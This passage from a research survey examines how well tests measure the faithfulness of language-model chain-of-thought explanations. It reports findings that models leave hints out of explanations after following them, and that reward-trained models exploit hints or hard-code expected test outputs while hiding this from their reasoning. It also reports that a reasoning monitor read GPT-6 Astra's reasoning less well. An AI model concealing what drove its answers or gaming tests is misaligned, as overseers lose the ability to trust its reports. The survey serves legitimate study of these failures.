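Cox and colleagues conclude that the models often settle on an answer before they reason, except in logical deduction, where they compute it while reasoning. The differences between tasks support this conclusion, but those between models do not. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, yet its answers were also the most predictable. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict. A low prediction score may therefore sometimes mean only that the model's answers were erratic.

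Their term for these answers, "pre-committed", is also rather strong, because the reasoning text could still overturn a model's clear initial answer. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted a misleading chain of thought, 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed, although the probe had predicted answers on that task almost perfectly.

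### Steering the answer

Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer by adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations at every token the model wrote. For comparison, they added an equally large vector at right angles to $w$. The probe's direction changed more answers in every combination of model and task. The difference was greatest in the two largest models, mainly because the comparison vector changed fewer of their answers. In the smaller models, the comparison vector often changed about half of the answers, as one would expect if the model could only guess between two options.

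The reasoning often changed with the answer. One question asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. When steered towards "yes", the model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In another case, a model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called that same statement implausible. Cox and colleagues call the first pattern confabulation and the second non-entailment. In a sample of 200 steered responses, GPT-5 mini classified 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. Another 108, more than half the sample, were incoherent because they had both faults.

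Cox and colleagues argue that when the written reasoning doesn't entail the answer, the answer has bypassed that reasoning. But they were still steering the model when it wrote its answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. Until someone does so, the experiment shows that the steering direction can influence answers, but not that the answer the model favored before reasoning normally determines its final one.

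The results were much weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The probe did well only on anachronisms, with an AUROC above 0.9, and even there steering changed only slightly more answers than the comparison vector did. A probe can therefore predict answers well from a direction even when steering along it gives researchers almost no control over them.

### Detecting motivated reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used probes to detect when a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer. They asked three models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. They labelled the reasoning "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option and "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway. For most types of hint, they excluded explanations that mentioned the hint.

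Before the model had written anything, the probes detected motivated reasoning with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. They distinguished motivated from aligned reasoning about as well as GPT-5 nano, which could read the finished text. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly for Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison favoured the probes, because they had learned from labelled examples based on hundreds or thousands of questions, whereas GPT-5 nano is a small model and had only written instructions. A stronger model reading the text might do as well as the probes.

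Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked how accurately a probe could identify the option the hint had suggested as the model reasoned. In one layer of Qwen3 8B, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start, fell almost to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

That is possible, but a probe shows only that the information is present in a form that a classifier can use. At the end of the reasoning, probes for Qwen and Gemma identified the suggested option more than 86% of the time, and accuracy was still high when the model did not follow the hint. The probes that predict motivated reasoning in advance may be detecting uncertainty, since a hint is more likely to change the answer when the model is uncertain. Mirtaheri and Belkin did no steering, and they leave open whether the features their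 probes use help cause the behaviour.

### Only questions with matching answers

The unlearning and autoencoder tests both use only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. This rule is reasonable because, if a model says "summer" directly but "winter" after working through the hemispheres, changing its direct answer reveals little about how it reached "winter". But the rule excludes the questions on which reasoning made a difference, including every one where it corrected a mistake. Phi-3 mini's accuracy on the Sports questions rose from 61% to 79% with reasoning, so the rule removed at least 18% of them.

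The results therefore apply to explanations of answers that the model could have given anyway, where reasoning was least needed and post-hoc rationalisation is most likely. They should not be extended to long derivations. When a model works out the slope of a line in its third step, that number may exist only in the text. The model has no stored fact to unlearn, and it may compute nothing corresponding to the slope when it answers directly. Tutek and colleagues chose language tasks partly because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. Editing or resampling the text is the more informative test for a step like the slope.

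The same answer can also come from different routes, as the two ways of reaching "winter" show. To check which route a model took, researchers would need an independent description of its computation, which is hard to obtain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still lack the tools to trace how a large network arrives at a given prediction. So none of these tests can be checked against a full ground truth. If making a model forget a step doesn't change its answer, researchers still can't tell whether the model never used the step or had another way to reach that answer.

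## Planted hints that the explanation leaves out

Editing, resampling and unlearning all start from the explanation and look for signs that the model used it. A hint test starts from a cause. The experimenter adds a cue to the prompt that favours one answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions it:

1. Ask the question without the hint and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
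3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have a person or a judge model decide whether the explanation mentions the hint.

Suppose a model answers "winter" to the season question. The experimenter adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is summer", and the model now answers "summer", with the explanation "Canada is in the southern hemisphere". The explanation fails if it doesn't mention the professor.

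### Mention rates since 2023

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. Their cues included worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, and answers attributed to an expert. According to *Lie to Me*, the cues swayed the models' answers on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, but the models never mentioned the cues in their explanations.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. After models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, their explanations mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

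Richard Young repeated the test for *Lie to Me* in March 2026, with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. The table gives the share of switched cases that passed under two judging methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, any explanation with telltale words such as "professor believes" passed, and three judge models assessed the rest.

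| What the hint tells the model | Sonnet 4 (%) | Words first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

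The sixth hint, which moved the target answer to position A, rarely changed an answer, so Young left it out of this comparison.

With Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models' rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed since the earlier test. These rates therefore depend on the whole experimental set-up as much as on the model.

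The results in the professor row depend heavily on what counts as a mention. If an explanation begins "The professor thinks it's summer, but let me work it out" and then argues for summer, the word search counts it as a mention. Sonnet 4 may not, because the argument doesn't seem to rest on the professor's opinion.

Whether readers learn about the hints also depends on which text they see. A rougher keyword count found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

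OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the closest recent results from a laboratory. In one test, Astra diagnosed patients from case data that sometimes included the patient's own opinion. A monitor model read only Astra's reasoning and judged whether the opinion had influenced the diagnosis. The monitor did worse with Astra's reasoning than with that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, even when comparing longer chains of the same length. The opinion shifted Astra's diagnoses, but in its reasoning Astra seemed to reach them independently. However, Astra cited the opinion in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI's scores combine the monitor's hits with its false alarms, so they can't be compared with the mention rates above.

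### What the experimenter knows

The main strength of the hint test is that, unlike in the other tests, the experimenter independently knows one real cause of the answers and can check the explanation against it. Because the two prompts differ only in the hint, if "summer" is much more common with the hint than without it, the hint made the difference. Explanations that discuss only geography have then left out something important.

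But the experimenter knows this about the cases as a group, not about each one. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), which describes the method behind the Astra scores, give the example of a model that guesses among four options. When it sees a hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. It therefore gives the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. From these two rates, the experimenter can infer that the hint caused at least

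$$\frac{0.85-0.25}{0.85}\approx 71\%$$

of the hinted answers. The true share is 0.80/0.85, or 94%, but the experimenter can't know that, or tell which answers were guesses.

This matters most for weak hints. In *Lie to Me*, the model switched answers in only 186 of 5,976 runs when the hint was to move the target answer to position A. If chance produces about that many switches under any hint, chance accounts for more than a quarter of the 650 switches in the table's first row. Leaving a hint out of an explanation is correct when the hint had no effect.

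One solution is to make lucky guesses almost impossible. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, used maths questions with whole-number answers and kept only those the model got wrong in all ten attempts. A right answer therefore almost certainly came from the hint.

### The objection from incompleteness

Zaman and Srivastava accept that explanations omit hints but argue that this doesn't make them unfaithful, because any short account of a model's computation must leave things out. An explanation might omit the hint and still describe other things that led to the answer, or mention the hint when something else decided the answer. In their view, the hint test measures whether a model reports a known influence, which is useful but different from faithfulness.

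They tested three small models on science questions and StrategyQA, with three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer in data tags, and black squares marking the hinted option. In nearly every combination, at least 80% of the switched cases failed. They then gave the failed explanations the filler and unlearning tests. An explanation passes the filler test if the answer changes when dots replace the reasoning, and the unlearning test if the answer changes when the model forgets a step. The table shows results for two of the models, combined across all three sets of questions. The third model, Llama 3 8B, often wrote an empty explanation when it saw a hint.

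| Model and hint | Fail the hint test | Of these, pass filler | Of these, pass unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, professor | 98% | 32% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, data tags | 100% | 44% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, black squares | 99% | 48% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B, professor | 82% | 38% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 4B, data tags | 99% | 16% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B, black squares | 99% | 48% | 46% |

The filler results are better evidence than the unlearning test that the reasoning text affected the answer. The filler test removes the reasoning but keeps the hint in the prompt, so if the model no longer gives the hinted answer, the hint alone was not enough and the text mattered. The unlearning test covers only cases where the model gives the hinted answer even without reasoning. The hint was enough in those cases, so a pass may show only that the answer was easy to change.

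But the filler results also support the other side, since in every row more than half of the silent explanations could be removed without changing the answer. In a follow-up with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, only 1 of 659 silent explanations passed the filler test when the hint was in data tags.

The judge model was unreliable at identifying which explanations mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava checked 100 of its verdicts by hand, and their reported error rates imply that people found 16 mentions and the judge found 14, with only 5 in common. The totals are close, so the high failure rates are probably about right. Results on the other two tests also changed little when the researchers kept only explanations that contained none of the hint's words.

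### At least one mention in k samples

If explanations omit the hint because they are selective, Zaman and Srivastava reason, the model should mention it in some other sample. They drew 128 samples per question and kept the $n$ samples that gave the hinted answer. If $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one mention is

$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

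With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B scored close to 0.9 at $k=16$, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With data tags or black squares, extra samples barely helped the small models. The researchers conclude that much of what looks like unfaithfulness is incompleteness in the explanations.

I don't think the measure can support this. Suppose 40 samples give the hinted answer and 4 of them mention the professor. The score is 0.10 at $k = 1$ and 0.88 at $k = 16$, but 90% of the explanations still don't mention the professor. The score can never fall as $k$ grows, and it will rise whenever a mention is possible, regardless of why the other explanations leave the professor out.

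Zaman and Srivastava reply that if models were only occasionally faithful, the scores should rise in a similar way for every type of hint. But how much a score rises depends on how often the model mentions that type of hint. In the original test, Gemma mentioned the professor in 18% of switched cases and the data tags in about 0.5%. If each sample had a constant 0.5% chance of mentioning the tags, a set of sixteen samples would include a mention only 8% of the time, so the score would look almost flat.

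The judge's false alarms also accumulate across samples, because one is enough for a question to count. The judge reported a mention in about 11% of the explanations where people found none. If it did so independently in each sample, a model that never mentioned the hint would score about 0.84 at $k=16$. The errors are unlikely to be independent or equally common for every model and hint.

Drawing more samples also doesn't make any one explanation longer. Guan and colleagues found that a monitor can usually learn more from longer reasoning. But in Anthropic's experiment, the explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, and Young found no consistent relationship across 12 models between length and how often the hint was mentioned.

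It is also the wrong measure for someone deciding whether to trust an answer. A reader usually sees one explanation, so a mention of the professor in one of fifteen others doesn't help. The measure could be useful to an auditor who can draw many samples and wants to learn which influences a model can report.

### Hints that act through the text

Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis is better evidence for their view. It separates the effect that a hint has directly from the effect it has by changing the reasoning. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning that the model writes for each. For the hinted answer $a$,

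$$\text{direct effect}=P(a\mid x_h,c)-P(a\mid x,c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect}=P(a\mid x,c_h)-P(a\mid x,c)$$

The table gives invented probabilities of "summer" for the season question.

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Question with the hint | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The direct effect is 0.20. The indirect effect is 0.40, measured by moving the text "Canada is in the southern hemisphere, so it is summer" into a prompt that doesn't mention a professor. The two don't add up to the total change of 0.85 because the hint and the text can reinforce each other.

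The researchers used only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions. The direct effect was usually larger for data tags, and the indirect effect was usually larger for black squares. Qwen3 32B was an exception, because its reasoning with data tags made the hinted answer less likely.

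A positive indirect effect could arise simply because the reasoning states the answer. If the reasoning ends with "so it is summer", a model given that reasoning will tend to answer "summer", whatever the earlier steps contributed.

Macar and colleagues get around this by moving progressively longer parts of a chain of thought to a copy of the question without the hint. They chose 40 exam questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion made a version of DeepSeek-R1 give the hinted answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they took one chain of thought that followed the suggestion without mentioning it, cut it after every sentence, and had the model finish each part 100 times. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more of the chain was included, instead of jumping at the end.

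In "nudged reasoning", the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt included a hint. But the chains were selected because they ended in the hinted answer. A chain that reached the same wrong answer through a mistake unrelated to the hint might show a similar rise, so the experiment would be stronger with such chains as a control.

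These results show that a hint can influence the answer through the text of the explanation, but they do not show that the text gives the model's reasons. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the explanation written with the hint treats an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be kept clear. A model could write such a step because the hint had already inclined it towards an answer, and then rely on the step to reach that answer, which would make the step both a rationalisation and a cause of the answer.

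### Hints that take some working out

Most hint tests use clues that a model can understand at once, so the model has little need to write about them. METR therefore created 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which gave the answer only after a calculation. If a clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7, it has misreported where the calculation came from but shown the steps. METR counts this as faithful under a relaxed definition, which requires the model either to mention the clue or to show every major step in solving it.

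Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B did not reliably mention even the hard clues. But by the relaxed standard, the researchers found only three possible failures in 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't solve without written reasoning. A detector given the question and the model's output, but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of the others.

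The researchers had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models follow the clues reliably, which may have made the models more open about using them. The detector's task was also easier than it sounds, because the models couldn't solve the questions in the clue-using runs on their own, so a right answer without adequate working was already suspicious. In the diagnosis test, by contrast, Astra could give a plausible medical case for its answer.

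### What each side has established

The hint tests show that a model can leave out something that changed its answer, and that someone who reads only that explanation may have no way to notice. Zaman and Srivastava show that explanations that don't mention the hint sometimes help produce the answer, so a failed hint test alone doesn't prove that the written steps had no effect on it. They haven't shown that most omissions are due to a lack of space, or that the stated steps would have led the model to the same answer without the hint.

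An explanation can give a real cause of a decision and still leave out another. In the job-interview experiment by Macar and colleagues, each résumé appeared under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. Sentences that called a candidate overqualified made a rejection more likely. But the names affected which considerations the model raised, and models almost never mention such influences. A rejected candidate who read only about being overqualified would learn a real cause of the decision but not the influence of their name, which might be grounds for a complaint.

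## Whether the tests of faithfulness agree

The same explanation can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. Some explanations in the hint experiments left the hint out, yet the model changed its answer when dots replaced them. Since researchers can't check either result against the model's actual route to its answer, they rely on substitutes:

- labels from people or models that read the explanation
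- models trained to depend on their written reasoning to different degrees
- explanations written to fit an answer that the experimenter supplied
- agreement between tests that work in different ways

### Labels from readers

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected labels for individual explanations in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, since a user has to judge the one in front of them. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered questions on logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biomedicine. Two specialists in language model reasoning labelled the explanations separately. They then discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, cross-checked each other's labels, and discarded what they couldn't settle. They judged 389 of the remaining 1,183 explanations unfaithful. Their final agreement was high (Cohen's κ of 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the subject), but they had already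 discussed the hard cases, so this doesn't show that two new readers would agree as closely.

The annotators attributed about 42% of the unfaithful explanations to post-hoc reasoning and 58% to "spurious reasoning chains", whose steps don't really connect to the question or the answer. The most common single fault was a skipped step.

Shen and colleagues then tried eleven ways to detect the unfaithful explanations. The table shows the F1 of each of the eight they ran on all four models, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and subject.

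| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 34 |
| Removing steps | 36 |
| Paraphrasing | 40 |
| Early answering | 41 |
| Inserting mistakes | 45 |
| Model judge, step by step | 55 |
| Model judge, whole explanation | 62 |

The tests that edit the text hardly agree with the annotators, with an average κ of 0.06 for early answering and 0.20 for inserted mistakes. The whole-explanation judge reached a κ of 0.30 to 0.67 on logic and algebra.

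### What readers can and can't see

The model judge's high score shows that a model can apply the annotators' rules for reading explanations, but not that model judges detect unfaithfulness best. The annotators saw only the question, the explanation and the answer, so Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people can't judge faithfulness by inspection applies to them too. The judge's prompt also repeats the annotators' definitions, including both categories of fault. Early answering may have scored low only because it measures something different from what those rules measure.

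The annotators' labels in large part measure whether the reasoning is sound. An annotator would probably mark "Canada, snow, winter" as a skipped step, even if the model did reach its answer by that association. Some labels are also doubtful as readings of the text. In one published example, a model has to say what "coma" originally stood for. It writes that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concludes that it never stood for a phrase. The annotators marked this as overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, but the conclusion follows well enough from the word's origin. They also judged 52% of the explanations with wrong answers unfaithful, against 23% of those with right answers. Explanations with wrong answers may really be less faithful, or the wrong answers may have made the annotators suspicious.

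The best reply is that text can be good evidence of unfaithfulness, even if it can't prove faithfulness. If an explanation argues for one option throughout and the model then picks another, something outside the text probably decided the answer. Shen and colleagues describe their labels as observable signals and leave checking them against the model's internal processes to later work. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the benchmark. It separates "observable" faithfulness (valid, grounded and consistent with the answer) from "causal" faithfulness and targets only the first.

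The annotators' labels also have some support from outside the text. On algebra with Llama 3.1 8B, the inserted-mistakes test agreed with the annotators at a κ of 0.54, even though the annotators never intervened on the model and the test doesn't judge the quality of the argument. But with Qwen2.5 7B on the same subject, κ was only 0.11. The labels are therefore a reasonable record of visible faults. A fluent rationalisation may have none, so the label "faithful" is much weaker evidence than the label "unfaithful".

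### Measuring the route from prompt to answer

Another approach is to compare models that seem to differ in faithfulness and see whether a test ranks them correctly. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, do this for a set of measures that need no planted hint. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the chain of thought and $A$ the answer. In faithful reasoning, they argue, whatever in the prompt matters to the answer should reach it through the chain. They split this into three conditions:

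| Property | Condition | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $H(A\mid C)$ is low | Another model reads only the chain, and they compute the entropy of its answer |
| Completeness | $I(P;A\mid C)\approx 0$ | They stop the answer from attending to the prompt and see how far its probabilities move |
| Necessity | $A$ depends causally on $C$ | They stop the answer from attending to the chain and see how far its probabilities move |

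$H$ is entropy, and $I(P;A\mid C)$ is how much information the prompt adds about the answer once the chain is known. This "completeness" doesn't require the chain to mention every influence on the answer. Suppose a professor's remark in the prompt leads a model to write "Canada is in the southern hemisphere, so it is summer". That text determines the answer and the prompt adds nothing further, so the chain counts as complete without mentioning the professor.

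For completeness and necessity there is also a version based on gradients. The researchers measure how strongly the answer's loss responds to a tiny change in each token, and add up the results separately for the prompt, the chain and the answer. If the three totals are $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$, the chain's share is

$$\frac{G_C}{G_P+G_C+G_A}$$

and the prompt's share has $G_P$ on top. A high share for the chain indicates necessity, and a high share for the prompt indicates a shortcut. These are sums, so length matters. If every token had the same influence, a 300-token chain after a 100-token prompt would have a share of about 0.75, and a 900-token chain about 0.90.

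To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues tested them on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four judge models found that Qwen3 8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful. But the attention-blocking measure of necessity ranked DeepSeek-R1 higher, because hiding the chain of thought changed Qwen's answers less.

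Jia and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the measure, but it could also be a correct result. A model that writes "the professor says summer, so I'll go with summer" has disclosed the hint, but it hardly needs that sentence to reach its answer, because the professor's hint is still in the prompt. Disclosing a hint is different from relying on the written reasoning, and here the model that did more of one may have done less of the other. This matters for other papers too, because the filler test does something close to hiding the chain. With only two models, each measure also had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly by luck, however many questions the models answered.

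### Models trained to differ

A stronger check varies only how one model is trained. Jia and colleagues rewarded Gemma 3 4B when its repaired code passed a set of visible tests. Under every training method, the model learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the table almost never appeared in its reasoning. After training with three modified methods, designed to strengthen the route through the reasoning, the table appeared there much more often and the prompt's share of the gradient was lower.

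A fourth modified method had the same purpose but failed. The reasoning still didn't show the table, and the prompt's share stayed higher than with the other three. This suggests that the measure tracked what the model did, not just what the researchers intended. But the evidence covers only one kind of cheating, which leaves obvious signs in the text.

### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

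Developers who have good answers but no worked reasoning sometimes give a model both the question and the answer, ask it to write the steps in between, and train other models on the result. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this practice, which is useful for validation because the answer is known to come before the reasoning.

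They measure three kinds of "anchoring" to the supplied answer. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning, leaving out words already in the question. Trajectory anchoring is how much more predictable each token of the reasoning becomes when the model can see the answer. For question $Q$, answer $A$ and reasoning $R$, it is

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t}\bigl[H(r_t\mid Q,R_{<t})-H(r_t\mid Q,A,R_{<t})\bigr]$$

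where $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. Probabilistic anchoring is the fraction of the model's surprise at the answer that the reasoning removes. If the answer costs 2 bits per token without the reasoning and 0.5 with it, the score is 0.75.

For reference points, Peng and colleagues used reasoning written without the answer and, at the other extreme, the answer itself pasted in as the reasoning. They placed a trace in the "Reason" zone if its trajectory and probabilistic scores were both in the lower half of the resulting scale. Qwen3 4B wrote all the traces in this table with the answer in view:

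| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | In the "Reason" zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect question and answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| Also, don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| Write an abstract plan first, then follow it | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

Telling the model to hide the answer removed a few words that gave it away but tied the writing more closely to the answer. A reader checking for copied phrases would have thought the reasoning had improved. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear, but they are guessing at the mechanism.

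The 38% is harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues call the reasoning in this zone authentic, and a model that can see the answer may still work the problem out. But the measures may also miss well-disguised rationalisations, and the same doubt applies to the 54.8% after planning. We know the answer was visible for every trace, but we don't know which traces are rationalisations. Models trained on the planned traces did better on most benchmarks, which shows that those traces were better training material but not how the first model arrived at them.

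Probabilistic anchoring also conflicts with sufficiency. Both measure how predictable the reasoning makes the answer, but Jia and colleagues count a high value as a sign of faithfulness, while Peng and colleagues count it as a sign of rationalisation. The four steps about Australia and Canada make "winter" almost certain, so they would look faithful on one measure and suspicious on the other. The score alone doesn't distinguish a good derivation from a leaked answer. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that valid reasoning should make the answer more predictable, and treat only a disproportionate score as a warning.

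### Training for one test and measuring the others

If several tests measure the same property, a model trained to do better on one should improve on the rest. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* checks this with a method called FaithMATE. The researchers sample several explanations for each question and score them with one test. They then train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring explanation or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and run the other tests on the trained model. They use three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions.

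| Trained for | Measured on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| A text-editing test | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Text-based tests | 47 of 55 |
| A text-editing test | Another text-editing test | 96 of 144 |

The tests seem to share some signal, since unrelated tests would improve only about half the time if training moved their scores at random. Oddly, agreement is weaker among the four text-editing tests than between those tests and unlearning. Much of this weakness comes from the paraphrasing test, whose score got worse in 8 of 12 cases when training targeted the inserted-mistakes test. The paraphrasing score rises when a model's answer stays the same after an edit, while the other three scores rise when the answer changes. A model can learn to react to any change in its reasoning, which raises those three scores and lowers the paraphrasing score.

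The researchers could also raise other scores a lot without improving the score on the fourth test, paraphrasing. For Llama 3.1 8B on school science questions, training for the early-answering test raised the score on that test from 0.12 to 0.15. Merging the trained model's weights with those of a model trained for the filler test raised the score to 0.38. Judged by early answering alone, faithfulness had roughly tripled, but all six merged models did worse on paraphrasing than the untrained model.

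Several tests may improve together because training produces explanations that better support the model's answers, which gives the model more to rely on. Before training, one model chose a spa trip as good for health, but its explanation was that spas mainly offer beauty treatments. After training, its explanation was that a spa trip means rest, and rest is healthy. However, the explanations that improved most on the text-based tests were mostly not the ones that improved most on unlearning. The researchers say that they measure agreement between proxies and do not check whether any of them is valid. Tests can also agree because they share a weakness, such as sensitivity to how hard the question is.

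### Two tests on the same explanations

The tests' average scores can rise together even when the tests disagree about individual cases. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two published tests to explanations that four models wrote either on their own or after being given the right answer to explain. In the rewriting test, the model makes small edits to an explanation so that it supports a different answer. The model then answers the question again in a new session with the edited text, and the explanation passes if the model gives the new answer. The composite test averages three scores. One comes from a similar rewriting check, and the other two measure whether the explanation can be used to answer questions generated from it and whether the model detects that information is missing after the key words are removed.

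Despite the shared ingredient, the tests disagreed about roughly half the explanations. The counts are averages over the four models.

| Questions | Disagreement | Faithful only on the composite test | Faithful only on the rewriting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA (common sense, 310) | 48% | 104 | 46 |
| e-SNLI (entailment, 168) | 46% | 48 | 29 |
| SNARKS (sarcasm, 181) | 51% | 42 | 50 |
| Boolean expressions (250) | 53% | 65 | 67 |
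| Causal judgment (190) | 53% | 32 | 70 |
| GSM8K (school maths, 250) | 52% | 119 | 10 |

The composite was the more lenient test for all four models on ECQA, e-SNLI and GSM8K. Dhaini and colleagues describe the direction of the difference as consistent across models within each dataset, but on each of the other three datasets it is reversed for one model.

Disagreement on half the explanations is a very high rate. If one test passes half of them, an unrelated test will disagree with it half the time. Part of the disagreement comes from the cut-off, though. The composite score has no natural pass mark, so Dhaini and colleagues set it at the 75th percentile for each model and dataset, which ought to pass about a quarter of the explanations. Yet 158 of Mistral 7B's 250 GSM8K explanations passed the composite test and failed the other. Many explanations must have tied at the cut-off and passed.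 A different cut-off could change both how often the tests disagree and which one passes more explanations.

The choice of test mattered when Dhaini and colleagues put the six highest-scoring explanations into a prompt as worked examples. Compared with choosing examples at random, this lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 6 points when the scores came from the composite test and by 41 points when they came from the rewriting test. This doesn't show which test measures faithfulness better, since a faithful account of bad reasoning makes a poor example. Both tests give the model a finished explanation and measure whether it would follow the text, not whether the text describes how the model first reached its answer.

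### The tests side by side

Since the tests intervene at different points, a pass on each rules out something different:

| Test | What changes | What researchers observe | What a pass counts against | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The reasoning stops early | Whether the answer is already fixed | The model had settled on its answer by then | Easy questions look unfaithful, and plans look useless |
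| Inserted mistake | One step becomes false | Whether the answer changes | The model ignored the text | A model that corrects the error looks as if it ignored it |
| Filler | Dots replace the reasoning | Whether the answer changes | The prompt and extra tokens were enough | A model may use text that it could do without |
| Paraphrase | The wording | Whether the answer stays the same | The wording carries a hidden code | A model that ignores the text also passes |
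| Resampling | The model rewrites from one sentence onwards | The spread of final answers | The sentence made no difference | Steps the model would write anyway score near zero |
| True-thinking score | One step, with earlier steps intact and then corrupted | The answer's probability | The step had no effect even as a backup | Plans and early steps score low |
| Unlearning | The model's weights | The answer without reasoning | The answer didn't depend on what the step states | Forgetting may damage other knowledge or suppress the answer itself |
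| Removing shared features | The model's activations | The direct answer's probability | The features were active but had no effect | The features may represent only the answer |
| Steering along a probe | The activations during writing | Whether the answer changes | The probe found a mere correlation | Steering may act on the answer directly |
| Planted hint | The prompt | Whether the explanation mentions the hint | The explanation conceals the hint | The hint may not have caused that particular answer |
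| Blocking attention to the chain | What the answer can draw on | How far its probabilities move | The answer came straight from the prompt | A model that openly follows a hint may barely need its text |

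## Comparing the structure of repeated explanations

Most of the tests above require editing the reasoning, altering the model or planting something in the prompt. Asking the same question several times and comparing the explanations is simpler. Several researchers measure an explanation's uncertainty by how much it changes between runs, then check whether the uncertainty predicts faithfulness.

### Agreement between steps

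*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* contains an early measure of this kind. For two explanations $a$ and $b$ with $N_a$ and $N_b$ steps, it is

$$\text{agreement}(a,b)=\frac{1}{N_a+N_b}\left(\sum_i\max_j E(a_i,b_j)+\sum_j\max_i E(a_i,b_j)\right)$$

where $E$ is 1 if an entailment model finds that the two steps entail each other, and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of steps that have a partner in the other explanation. If one explanation contains all four steps of the season example and another leaves out the tilt of the Earth's axis, six of the seven steps have partners, so the agreement is 0.86. The researchers averaged the agreement between the original explanation and several others, which they obtained either by rewording the question or by sampling again.

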